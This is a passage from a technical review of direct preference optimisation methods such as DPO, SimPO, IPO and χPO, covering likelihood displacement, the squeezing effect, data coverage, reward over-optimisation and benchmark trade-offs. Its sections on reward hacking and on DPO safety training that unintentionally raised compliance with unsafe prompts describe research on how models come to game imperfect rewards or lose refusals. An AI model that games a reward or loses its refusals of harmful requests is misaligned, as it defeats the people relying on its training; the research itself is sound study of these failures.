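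The gradients overlap partly because the chosen and rejected answers share wording. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early model, to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. The chosen answer's probability rose when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were closely aligned.

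Suppose the chosen and rejected answers share the token "sentiment", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" in the chosen answer and 0.8 after "Negative" in the rejected one. Training raises the token's score in the first context with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and lowers it in the second with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the two contexts share parameters completely, the net push is −0.1, so the token becomes less likely even in the chosen answer. Each additional shared token lowers the chosen answer's probability a little more.

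The formula is only approximate. In the sentiment experiment, the measured gradients met the condition for the chosen answer's probability to rise, even in the runs where it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their first-order approximation, which treats the effect of each step as linear, is too rough there. The account explains the direction of many runs but doesn't reliably predict when the chosen answer's probability will start to fall.

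### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for training in which both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers decrease. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees, where the reply is a single token. After a round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the chosen token's average probability at the start of training and after its largest drop.

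| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Spelling variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

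The first row is harmless, because a "yes" with different spacing or capitals means the same thing. In the other three rows, the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, and part of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. A model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes". Shared wording can't explain this, since each answer is a single token.

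Razin and colleagues explain the result by the geometry of the model's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this embedding with that token's vector. To widen the margin, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of every token whose vector points that way.

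For example, suppose a single axis measures how negative a reply is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference between their vectors is 1 − 2 = −1, so training moves the embedding towards less negative replies. A small step of size s lowers the score of "Never" by 2s and that of "No" by s, but raises the score of "Yes" by s. The score of "No" therefore increases relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" increases relative to both.

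Training also adjusts the token vectors, and this part of the update always pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, a chosen one-token answer never loses probability. Yuan and colleagues prove a similar result, with the added assumption that the candidate tokens start out equally likely. Their result fits their GPT-2 experiment, in which the probability of the chosen one-word label rose. It doesn't explain the falls in the table, which must come from changes to the embedding. Whether a chosen one-token answer loses probability in practice seems to depend on the model and the preference pair.

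For longer answers, the theory leads to a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, which should cause more displacement. To test this, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group with DPO. In all three model families, displacement increased with every step up in score. Chosen answers gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a lot in the high-scoring ones. Earlier work had proposed that the cause was the number of word changes needed to turn one answer into the other, but that number did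 not predict displacement.

High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Nearly all hidden embeddings in these models have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. Length normalisation may therefore matter, but Razin and colleagues ran their experiments with DPO and IPO, and covered SimPO only in theory. In that theory, dividing by length helps the chosen answer when it is shorter than the rejected one. Their formula also implies that it hurts the chosen answer when it is longer, which agrees with the entanglement condition. Normalisation therefore protects against displacement in the pairs where DPO is most prone to it, but loses some of DPO's protection in the others.

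The most serious example of displacement comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the better one. DPO then lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. As with "No" and "Never", training widened the gap between two similar refusals, and compliant answers became more likely. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, refusal rates no longer fell.

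Displacement is often harmless, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, since DPO has improved many models in general use. The risk is greater where few answers are correct, as in a mathematics problem, because almost any answer that gains probability from a correct one is wrong.

Some fall in the chosen answer's probability may be hard to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that DPO always lowers this probability, because the average fall in log-probability equals a KL divergence between the reference model and the policy, which can't be negative. The equality is exact for answers sampled from the reference model, since no other model gives them a higher average log-probability. Chosen answers follow the reference model's distribution only approximately, for example after SFT on the same answers, and their probability can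 rise, as it did in the low-scoring groups above. Even so, a moderate fall is a normal result of changing the policy and does not by itself show harm.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a training step on one answer changes the model's predictions for others. They attribute the falling probability of chosen answers to the half of the DPO gradient that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The probability removed from the rejected answer moves mainly to whichever answer is already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

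The effect comes from how a model turns scores into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers log π(l|x) also raises the score of every other token, in proportion to that token's current probability. The table shows the result for four tokens with independent scores and a step of size 2.

| Token | Before | After pushing the rejected token down | After a full DPO-style step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
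| Chosen token | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Another token | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Rejected token | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

In the third column, removing a rejected token that had only 1% of the probability moves 17 percentage points to the favourite, and the chosen token loses more than a third of its probability. The last column adds the push that raises the chosen token, so the changes to the other scores cancel and the chosen token's probability rises sharply.

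Razin and colleagues base their objection on this cancellation. In Ren and Sutherland's simplified setting, with one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding, the upward push always outweighs the squeezing, so squeezing alone can't explain displacement. But the cancellation is exact only when both pushes act on the same prediction. Once two longer answers diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, so the upward push on one no longer fully offsets the squeezing on the other. The objection shows that the explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't rule out squeezing in real training.

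The two accounts also differ about which answers gain probability. Under the squeezing effect, the policy concentrates probability on the answers that were already most likely, so its text becomes more repetitive. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* connects the framework to models that keep repeating simple phrases, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment, reports that negative gradients amplify this repetition and lower both answers' probabilities. In Razin and colleagues' account, answers that mean the opposite of the chosen one can gain probability, which is more dangerous when the chosen answer is a refusal.

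*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the policy already assigns very low probability. The gradient for such an answer remains large, and the weight in DPO's loss often doesn't shrink enough to compensate.

Reference-free losses should do better on this point, although Ren and Sutherland developed their explanation for DPO. DPO starts every pair at a weight of 0.5, however unlikely the rejected answer is, whereas SimPO's weight depends on the policy's own margin. If the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected one −3, then with β at 2 and γ at 1 the reward margin is 4.4 and the weight is only 0.03. SimPO therefore barely pushes down a rejected answer that is already much less likely than the chosen one. Length normalisation also keeps a long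 rejected answer from dominating the step. SimPO still pushes down rejected answers that are likely under the policy.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds an explanation of the speed, finding that the downward push makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. In ordinary training, an error along a direction with curvature c shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηc per step, where η is the learning rate. When training pushes an answer's probability down, the error instead grows by a factor of about 1 + ηc. Over 50 steps, an ηc of 0.01 multiplies the error by about 1.6, while an ηc of 0.1 multiplies it by about 117. A few high-curvature directions can therefore dominate the change in the policy. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon, which the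 objection by Razin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt.

### Data coverage

Displaced probability does harm when it goes to poor answers that are never paired with better ones in the data. If the third answer in the opening example appeared in a pair and lost, training would lower its probability too. Coverage is the term for how well the data represent the answers a policy might write.

Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the process that produced the dataset generates answer y. Under Raheja and Pochhi's definition, the data cover a policy well if the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over the policy's own answers is below some constant. Suppose the third answer made up 1% of the data and the other two shared the rest equally. The average would be about 16 for the starting policy and 81 for the policy whose chosen answer fell. If the data could never contain the third answer, the average would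 be infinite for both policies.

Global coverage requires the limit to hold for every policy, while partial coverage requires it only for the optimal one. Raheja and Pochhi credit Song and colleagues with proving that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, but online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. Unlike an offline loss, online training scores the new answers a policy generates as it drifts.

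Global coverage is a very strict requirement, since "every policy" includes one that writes only nonsense, and no preference dataset contains much nonsense. The theorem establishes when success is guaranteed, but it does not show that failure is likely otherwise. Offline training still works in many cases, which suggests that pretrained models generalise sensibly to answers outside the data.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

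A natural response is to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak for this. It grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref, so a policy that overestimates the reward of poorly covered answers can move far towards them with little penalty.

They propose a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. Up to constants, this divergence is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers, the same quantity as in the definition of coverage but with the reference model in place of the data. So if the reference model generated the data, the penalty directly discourages the policy from writing answers that the data cover poorly.

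The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), keeps DPO's logistic loss but replaces log z in the implicit reward, where z is π/π_ref, with

z + log z

The loss also clips the reward margin at a limit tied to the largest possible reward. The extra z greatly limits how much the policy can favour overrated answers. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer seems better by 1 than a typical answer, whose probability stays the same as under the reference model. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy makes the overrated answer about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. With the added term, z + log z has to rise from 1 to 11, so the answer becomes only about 8.8 times as likely.

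In exchange, Huang and colleagues obtain a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the comparison policy, not every policy. They call this requirement single-policy concentrability.

With β at 1 and no clipping, the χPO loss for the opening example is 0.0072 when the chosen answer's probability falls and 0.0014 when it rises. Unlike DPO, χPO therefore gives the better outcome a lower loss. But 0.0072 is still far below the initial loss of 0.69, so the pairwise loss gives only a weak signal against displacement.

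### Two types of reward hacking

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that a rare comparison can be as damaging as a missing one. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a policy does well on an imperfect learned reward and badly on the true one. In its setting, the learned reward is imperfect because chance affects which answer wins a comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose true reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time. These errors average out over many comparisons, but an answer that appears only once may be mislabelled.

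Type I reward hacking occurs when a poor answer that rarely appears in the preference data wins its comparisons by chance, so training raises its probability. Type II occurs when a good answer that rarely appears loses by chance, so training lowers its probability even if the starting model correctly gave it a high one.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that several objectives are vulnerable, using problems with three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1. Proposition 1 shows that Type I can occur in some of these problems even when the best answers make up more than half of the data and the best available policy has a bounded KL divergence from the reference model. The trained policy's average reward is then more than 0.15 below the best policy's. Proposition 2 shows that Type II can occur when the starting model is already the best available policy, and training then lowers its average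 reward by more than 0.1. Each failure has a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%. More data doesn't remove this risk, because the results hold for any dataset of at least two samples in Proposition 1 and three in Proposition 2.

| Objective | Proposition 1 (a poor answer wins by luck) | Proposition 2 (a good answer loses by luck) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Any β | Any β |
| DPO with an SFT term | Not included | Any β |
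| IPO | Any τ | τ up to 1 |
| SimPO | Any β and γ | Any β and γ |
| χPO | β up to 1/3 | β up to 1 |

ORPO, CPO and the hinge losses do not appear in either proposition. The proofs do not use SimPO's length normalisation, because the three answers are single choices without a length.

The inclusion of χPO does not contradict the guarantee by Huang and colleagues, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The guarantee assumes that the starting model generated the preference data, so any answer the model often writes is also common in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian drop this assumption because developers often train on answers from other models, as in UltraFeedback. An answer can then be likely under the reference model but rare in the data, so staying close to the reference model does not protect against a mistaken label.

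The proofs also show that bounding the margin isn't enough to prevent the failures. Every policy in the proofs has scores between 0 and 1, so no answer can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another and the absolute margin can't exceed 1. An unbounded margin allows a policy to follow a wrong label much further, but a bounded one can still move probability to the wrong answer.

The propositions show that bad cases exist but don't establish how often they occur. In the three-answer problems, each answer has its own score, so little counteracts a single mistaken comparison. A language model learns from thousands of related pairs using shared parameters, so correct labels on similar answers can outweigh a wrong one. Experiments by Razin and colleagues show that this sharing can also spread an error to answers that no pair contains.

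## What offline training runs show about drift and quality

Only experiments on real models can show how often offline reference-free training does harm. A benchmark score can fall for several reasons, so it matters whether the researchers also measured how far the model moved from its starting point and tuned the competing methods equally well.

### SimPO's benchmark results

The largest set of results for SimPO comes from the paper that introduced it, in which Meng and colleagues compared it with eight other objectives on four starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table lists the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first and the Arena-Hard score second, both in percent.

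| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on Llama-3-Base and by 4.4 points on Llama-3-Instruct. Each of these win rates had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the gaps are probably real. SimPO's 1.2-point lead on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Instruct is within the margin of error. ORPO also has no reference model, but it scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with every starting model.

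Meng and colleagues tried 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO, with the same four learning rates for every method. Trying more settings raises the best score partly by luck. However, they also tried 12 combinations for R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, and SimPO still beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points.

Giving DPO SimPO's length normalisation is a better test of what the reference model contributes. On Mistral-Base this raised DPO's score from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO's 21.5%. On Mistral-Instruct it lowered the score from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The Base pairs had a strong length bias, whereas the chosen and rejected answers in the Instruct pairs were similar in length. Length normalisation can therefore account for nearly all of SimPO's advantage on Mistral-Base and none of it on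 Mistral-Instruct.

SimPO's advantage over DPO also shrank when the training data improved. In a later round, Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to pick the best and worst of Llama-3-Instruct's own answers. SimPO then had a length-controlled win rate of 53.7% and DPO 48.2%, but both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO's remaining lead came from answers that were about 11% shorter.

Only one result doesn't depend on an automatic judge. After SimPO training, Google's Gemma-2-9B rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. That test didn't include DPO. On the automatic benchmarks, SimPO scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 against 67.8% for DPO, and the two were level on Arena-Hard.

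### How far the trained models moved

Meng and colleagues measured KL divergence from the starting model on Mistral-Base at several values of β and described SimPO's as "reasonably small". Raising β lowered the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, but more sharply for DPO. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that without regularisation towards the reference model, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

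This measurement used the chosen answers from held-out pairs, so it doesn't rule out a larger change in the answers the model writes itself.

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the divergence on generated answers. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on pairs about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from a different dataset. A separate reward model scored the answers. The table shows the best result for each method, converted from percentages relative to DPO. The last row is the first row divided by the second.

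| | DPO | DPO with length normalisation | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per answer | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

SimPO moved about a fifth less from the starting model than DPO when measured per answer. This measure adds up differences over all the tokens in an answer, and SimPO's answers were 23% shorter. Per token, SimPO moved about as far as DPO, so its lower total seems to come from its shorter answers. Length-normalised DPO moved the least per token. It differs from SimPO mainly in having a reference model, and it stayed closer to the starting model than SimPO on both measures.

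The three methods produced answers of almost the same quality. Their average reward scores were within 0.05 points of one another, and in direct comparisons SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51% of the time and lost 48% of the time. Ahrabian and colleagues searched a wide range of settings for every method but tried more for SimPO, with 24 combinations of β and γ, compared with five values of β for DPO and six for its length-normalised version. They extended each range until the results levelled off or became very erratic.

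SimPO was also easier to tune. DPO's results dropped sharply between its best runs and those at the 75th percentile, while SimPO's did not. The researchers recommend trying SimPO first, but advise length-normalised DPO where a drastic departure from the starting model could damage other skills. At the best settings, the measured differences were much smaller than that warning suggests. The training pairs concerned safety, but the reward scores do not show whether the models produced fewer unsafe answers.

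### The target margin and β

The sweep over γ gives the clearest sign that larger margins can harm a SimPO model. As γ increased, held-out ranking accuracy kept rising, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. The reward margins and the likelihoods of chosen answers also became more spread out. Meng and colleagues suggest that pushing the margin further improves ranking but worsens calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities match the quality or frequency of its answers. They did not test this explanation. The evidence that drift caused the fall in win rate is also indirect, because they tracked the likelihood of chosen answers in the sweep and not the KL divergence.

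A lower β could improve the win rate on the weaker Mistral-Base despite a higher KL divergence. On Llama-3-Instruct, a β of 10 worked better than the 2 or 2.5 used in the main runs.

In SimPO, β controls how soon the gradient on a pair fades as training separates the two answers, although it cannot tie the policy to a reference model. In their later run with β at 10, Meng and colleagues set γ to 0.3 times β. At that ratio, the gradient weight is 0.5 when the chosen answer's average log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by 0.3, whatever the value of β. The weight drops to 0.05 at a difference of about 1.8 when β is 2, and at about 0.6 when β is 10. A high β therefore limits how far SimPO separates a pair in practice.

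Good values of β and γ differ between studies. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend a β of 1.0 or 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why SimPO's two constants are hard to set and replaces them with a single threshold. A developer can compute this threshold from the distribution of reward gaps before training, without trial runs. Many researchers keep values close to the original ones. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, used a β of 2 and a γ of 1.

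### Loss of mathematical skill

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard score answers by a judge model's preferences, so a model can do well on them while losing other abilities. Meng and colleagues therefore ran tests with known answers, and mathematics scores changed the most. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
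|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |

SimPO lowered accuracy with every starting model, by 15 points on Llama-3-Base and 18 on Llama-3-Instruct. DPO, which keeps the reference model, lowered it slightly more than SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct and about as much on Mistral-Base, but SimPO did clearly worse in the other two settings. Dropping the reference model may add to the loss, but it can't be the only cause.

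On Llama-3-Base, IPO lost 24 points, more than any other method, even though it has both a reference model and a finite target for each margin. ORPO has neither, and it gained almost four points.

Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's result largely to its SFT term, which CPO also has. This explanation fits most of the table, but RRHF, which also has an SFT term, reduced accuracy on Mistral-Base from 28.1% to 4.8%. Some methods may also have preserved mathematical ability because they changed the model less. On Llama-3-Instruct, ORPO and CPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by fewer than three points, whereas SimPO raised it by almost 19. Smaller changes can't explain the result on Llama-3-Base, where ORPO improved both scores.

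Meng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the general decline, including the choice of training data, a mismatch between the prompt formats in training and testing, and likelihood displacement. They did not test these explanations separately.

Other abilities held up better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, SimPO lowered scores by at most 1.5 points in this set-up. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, SimPO raised Llama-3-Base from 45.3% to 59.5%, compared with 53.5% for DPO. Meng and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign for safety training, but the evidence is weak because UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness and SimPO's design doesn't directly address safety or honesty.

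### Learning rate

Users complained that the SimPO models released by Meng and colleagues scored poorly on GSM8K and MMLU. In response, the team retrained Llama-3-Instruct at several learning rates. This time they tested it without worked examples in the prompt, so the GSM8K scores are not comparable with those above.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
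| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model gained 18.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost only 1.5 on GSM8K. Doubling the rate added another nine points on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered the GSM8K score by almost 20. A developer who looked only at the chat benchmark would choose the model with the worst GSM8K score. SimPO's earlier run on Llama-3-Instruct, which scored 50.7% on GSM8K, had also used the highest rate.

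This is the best evidence that SimPO can change a model too much, because the loss function stayed the same and only the learning rate varied. But the experiment didn't include DPO at the same learning rates, so it can't show whether a reference model would have prevented the damage. It also didn't measure KL divergence, so the link to policy drift is an inference.

Some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in how the model responds to questions rather than a loss of knowledge. On MMLU, the released model scored about half a point below its starting model with five worked examples in the prompt, but almost seven points below without them. On GSM8K, it lost 13 points with worked examples and 21 without.

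The learning rate matters so much because it limits how far the weights can move. The Adam optimiser usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a weight can therefore move by at most about 0.0005 over the roughly 470 steps in one pass through UltraFeedback, and the same limit applies to DPO.

The safe range of learning rates varies between models. Meng and colleagues searched between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for all methods. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, a model trained with SimPO can produce incoherent sentences or completely repetitive text. But *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ran a separate search and found that 8 × 10⁻⁶ worked best for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In tests by Meng and colleagues, the learning rate that lowered Llama-3-Instruct's GSM8K score by 21 points left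 Gemma 2's score unchanged at 87.4%. Meng and colleagues do not know why the two model families react so differently.

### Over-optimisation during training

If a higher learning rate can take a model past its best point, so can more training steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in RLHF. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human raters and used its labels to train a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

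R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula returns to zero, the starting level, at d = exp(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far from the start. In terms of KL divergence, all of the improvement is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

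DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the same thing would happen. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with seven values of β, and measured the KL divergence and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human ones.

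For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The formula from RLHF fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the RLHF formula, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for that formula.

With a low β, which allows a large divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. After that, the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept growing. One pass, the usual length of a SimPO run, can therefore be long enough to cause over-optimisation.

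Smaller models did worse. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than larger models did, and it began to over-optimise almost immediately. Results from small models may therefore overstate the problem for large ones.

The hinge loss stops pushing a pair apart once the relative margin reaches 1/β, but it over-optimised about as much as DPO, which has no such limit. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and usually reached a lower KL divergence at the same β. With the largest model, it showed little or no decline. This may be because IPO, unlike the hinge loss, pulls back a margin that has overshot its target.

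All three losses in the experiment used a reference model. The results show that a reference model doesn't prevent over-optimisation, but they don't show whether removing it makes the decline start earlier or go further.

The peak is also hard to find. Rafailov and colleagues compared the win rates of many checkpoints with their loss and with the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward. They found almost no relationship for DPO and the hinge loss, and a weak one for IPO only because larger models did better on both measures. Penalising answer length didn't remove the problem.

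The likelihood of chosen answers was more informative. As it fell on held-out data, the win rate first improved and then declined. A developer who stopped training as soon as the likelihood began to fall would therefore stop too soon.

### Comparisons with more equal tuning

Because β, the learning rate and the length of training strongly affect the results, a comparison between objectives can depend on how much tuning each one received. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, compares DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO on an early version of its model, using UltraFeedback as the training data. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. Two SimPO runs, with β at 2 and at 10, scored 51.8 and 52.9.

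Both runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, at which Llama-3-Instruct had kept its mathematical ability, so an unusually high rate doesn't explain the poor scores. But the developers tried only two of SimPO's many possible settings, and they tuned length-normalised DPO further only after it had performed best. SimPO made this model worse at those two settings, though we can't tell from the scores whether it also made the model drift further than the other methods did.

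Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, came closest to treating the methods equally. They compared eight objectives, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and on Mistral-7B. Every method started from the same SFT model and was tuned over at least six values of β and four learning rates. They also measured the KL divergence from the starting model.

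To fit ORPO into this design, they multiplied its log odds by a constant β and removed its SFT term, because the model had already been through SFT. This version has no explicit link to the starting model. In a preliminary test on the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. With the SFT term left in, ORPO reached 13.4% from the same starting point. This may be why ORPO did poorly in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, who kept the term.

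With tuned settings, the differences mostly disappeared. In forum-post summarisation, GPT-4o preferred the 3-billion-parameter model's summary between 90.2% and 91.6% of the time after training with each of the four methods named above, compared with 35.6% before preference training. On general instructions, ORPO did best overall with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With Mistral-7B, SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score and IPO the highest length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2. Neither the methods with a reference model nor those without one had a consistent advantage.

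Results depended more on whether the loss uses the gap between the scores of the two answers, as it does in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The other four objectives raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately, whatever the gap. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama and with Mistral-7B, each of the four methods that use the gap beat all of the other four. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the separate losses waste updates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

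In plots of quality against KL divergence for the 8-billion-parameter model, the four gap-based methods reached similar quality, with overlapping confidence intervals. The one difference between the curves was that, with a high β, the DPO model hardly moved from its starting point, while models trained with the odds-based losses still had a noticeable KL divergence. A likely reason is that every DPO pair starts with a relative margin of zero, so a tiny change is enough to satisfy the loss when β is high. With a reference-free loss, the model first has to reverse the pairs it initially ranks wrongly, whatever the value of β.

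The reference model did seem to help when the starting model was poor. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the training from models that had seen only part of the SFT data. With 10% of the data, about 21,000 examples, all methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full data. Between 1% and 5%, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO. This seems to conflict with the idea that a weak reference model should have less influence on training. However, the team reused the settings that worked best with the full SFT data, and the reference-free methods may have needed different ones for a weaker starting model.

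## What happens when the model trains on its own new answers

Online training is a harder test of a reference-free method because the policy can produce answers that no fixed dataset contains. Scoring these answers eases the coverage problem, but a policy that keeps sampling will eventually write something that a learned reward model overrates, and training then makes that kind of answer more likely. Offline training avoids this because it doesn't score the policy's new answers.

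Developers accept the risk because online training can produce better models. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to summarise forum posts, with a separate, stronger reward model as the judge. They compared DPO with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an online method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. GRPO with a KL penalty beat DPO on all four models, by 0.5 to 16.3 percentage points.

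### An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün ran the most direct test of online training without a reference model. They had related SimPO to an objective that rewards entropy and wanted to know whether that objective also works online, so their experiments used reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus rather than SimPO itself.

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write short summaries of forum posts from the TL;DR dataset. Each summary got a score r(x, y) from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The training algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. Çağatan and Akgün adjusted the reward in one of two ways:

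KL penalty: r(x, y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

entropy bonus: r(x, y) − (β/T) log π(y|x)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. The experiments used a β of 0.05 for the KL penalty and six values from 0.01 to 0.5 for the entropy bonus. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

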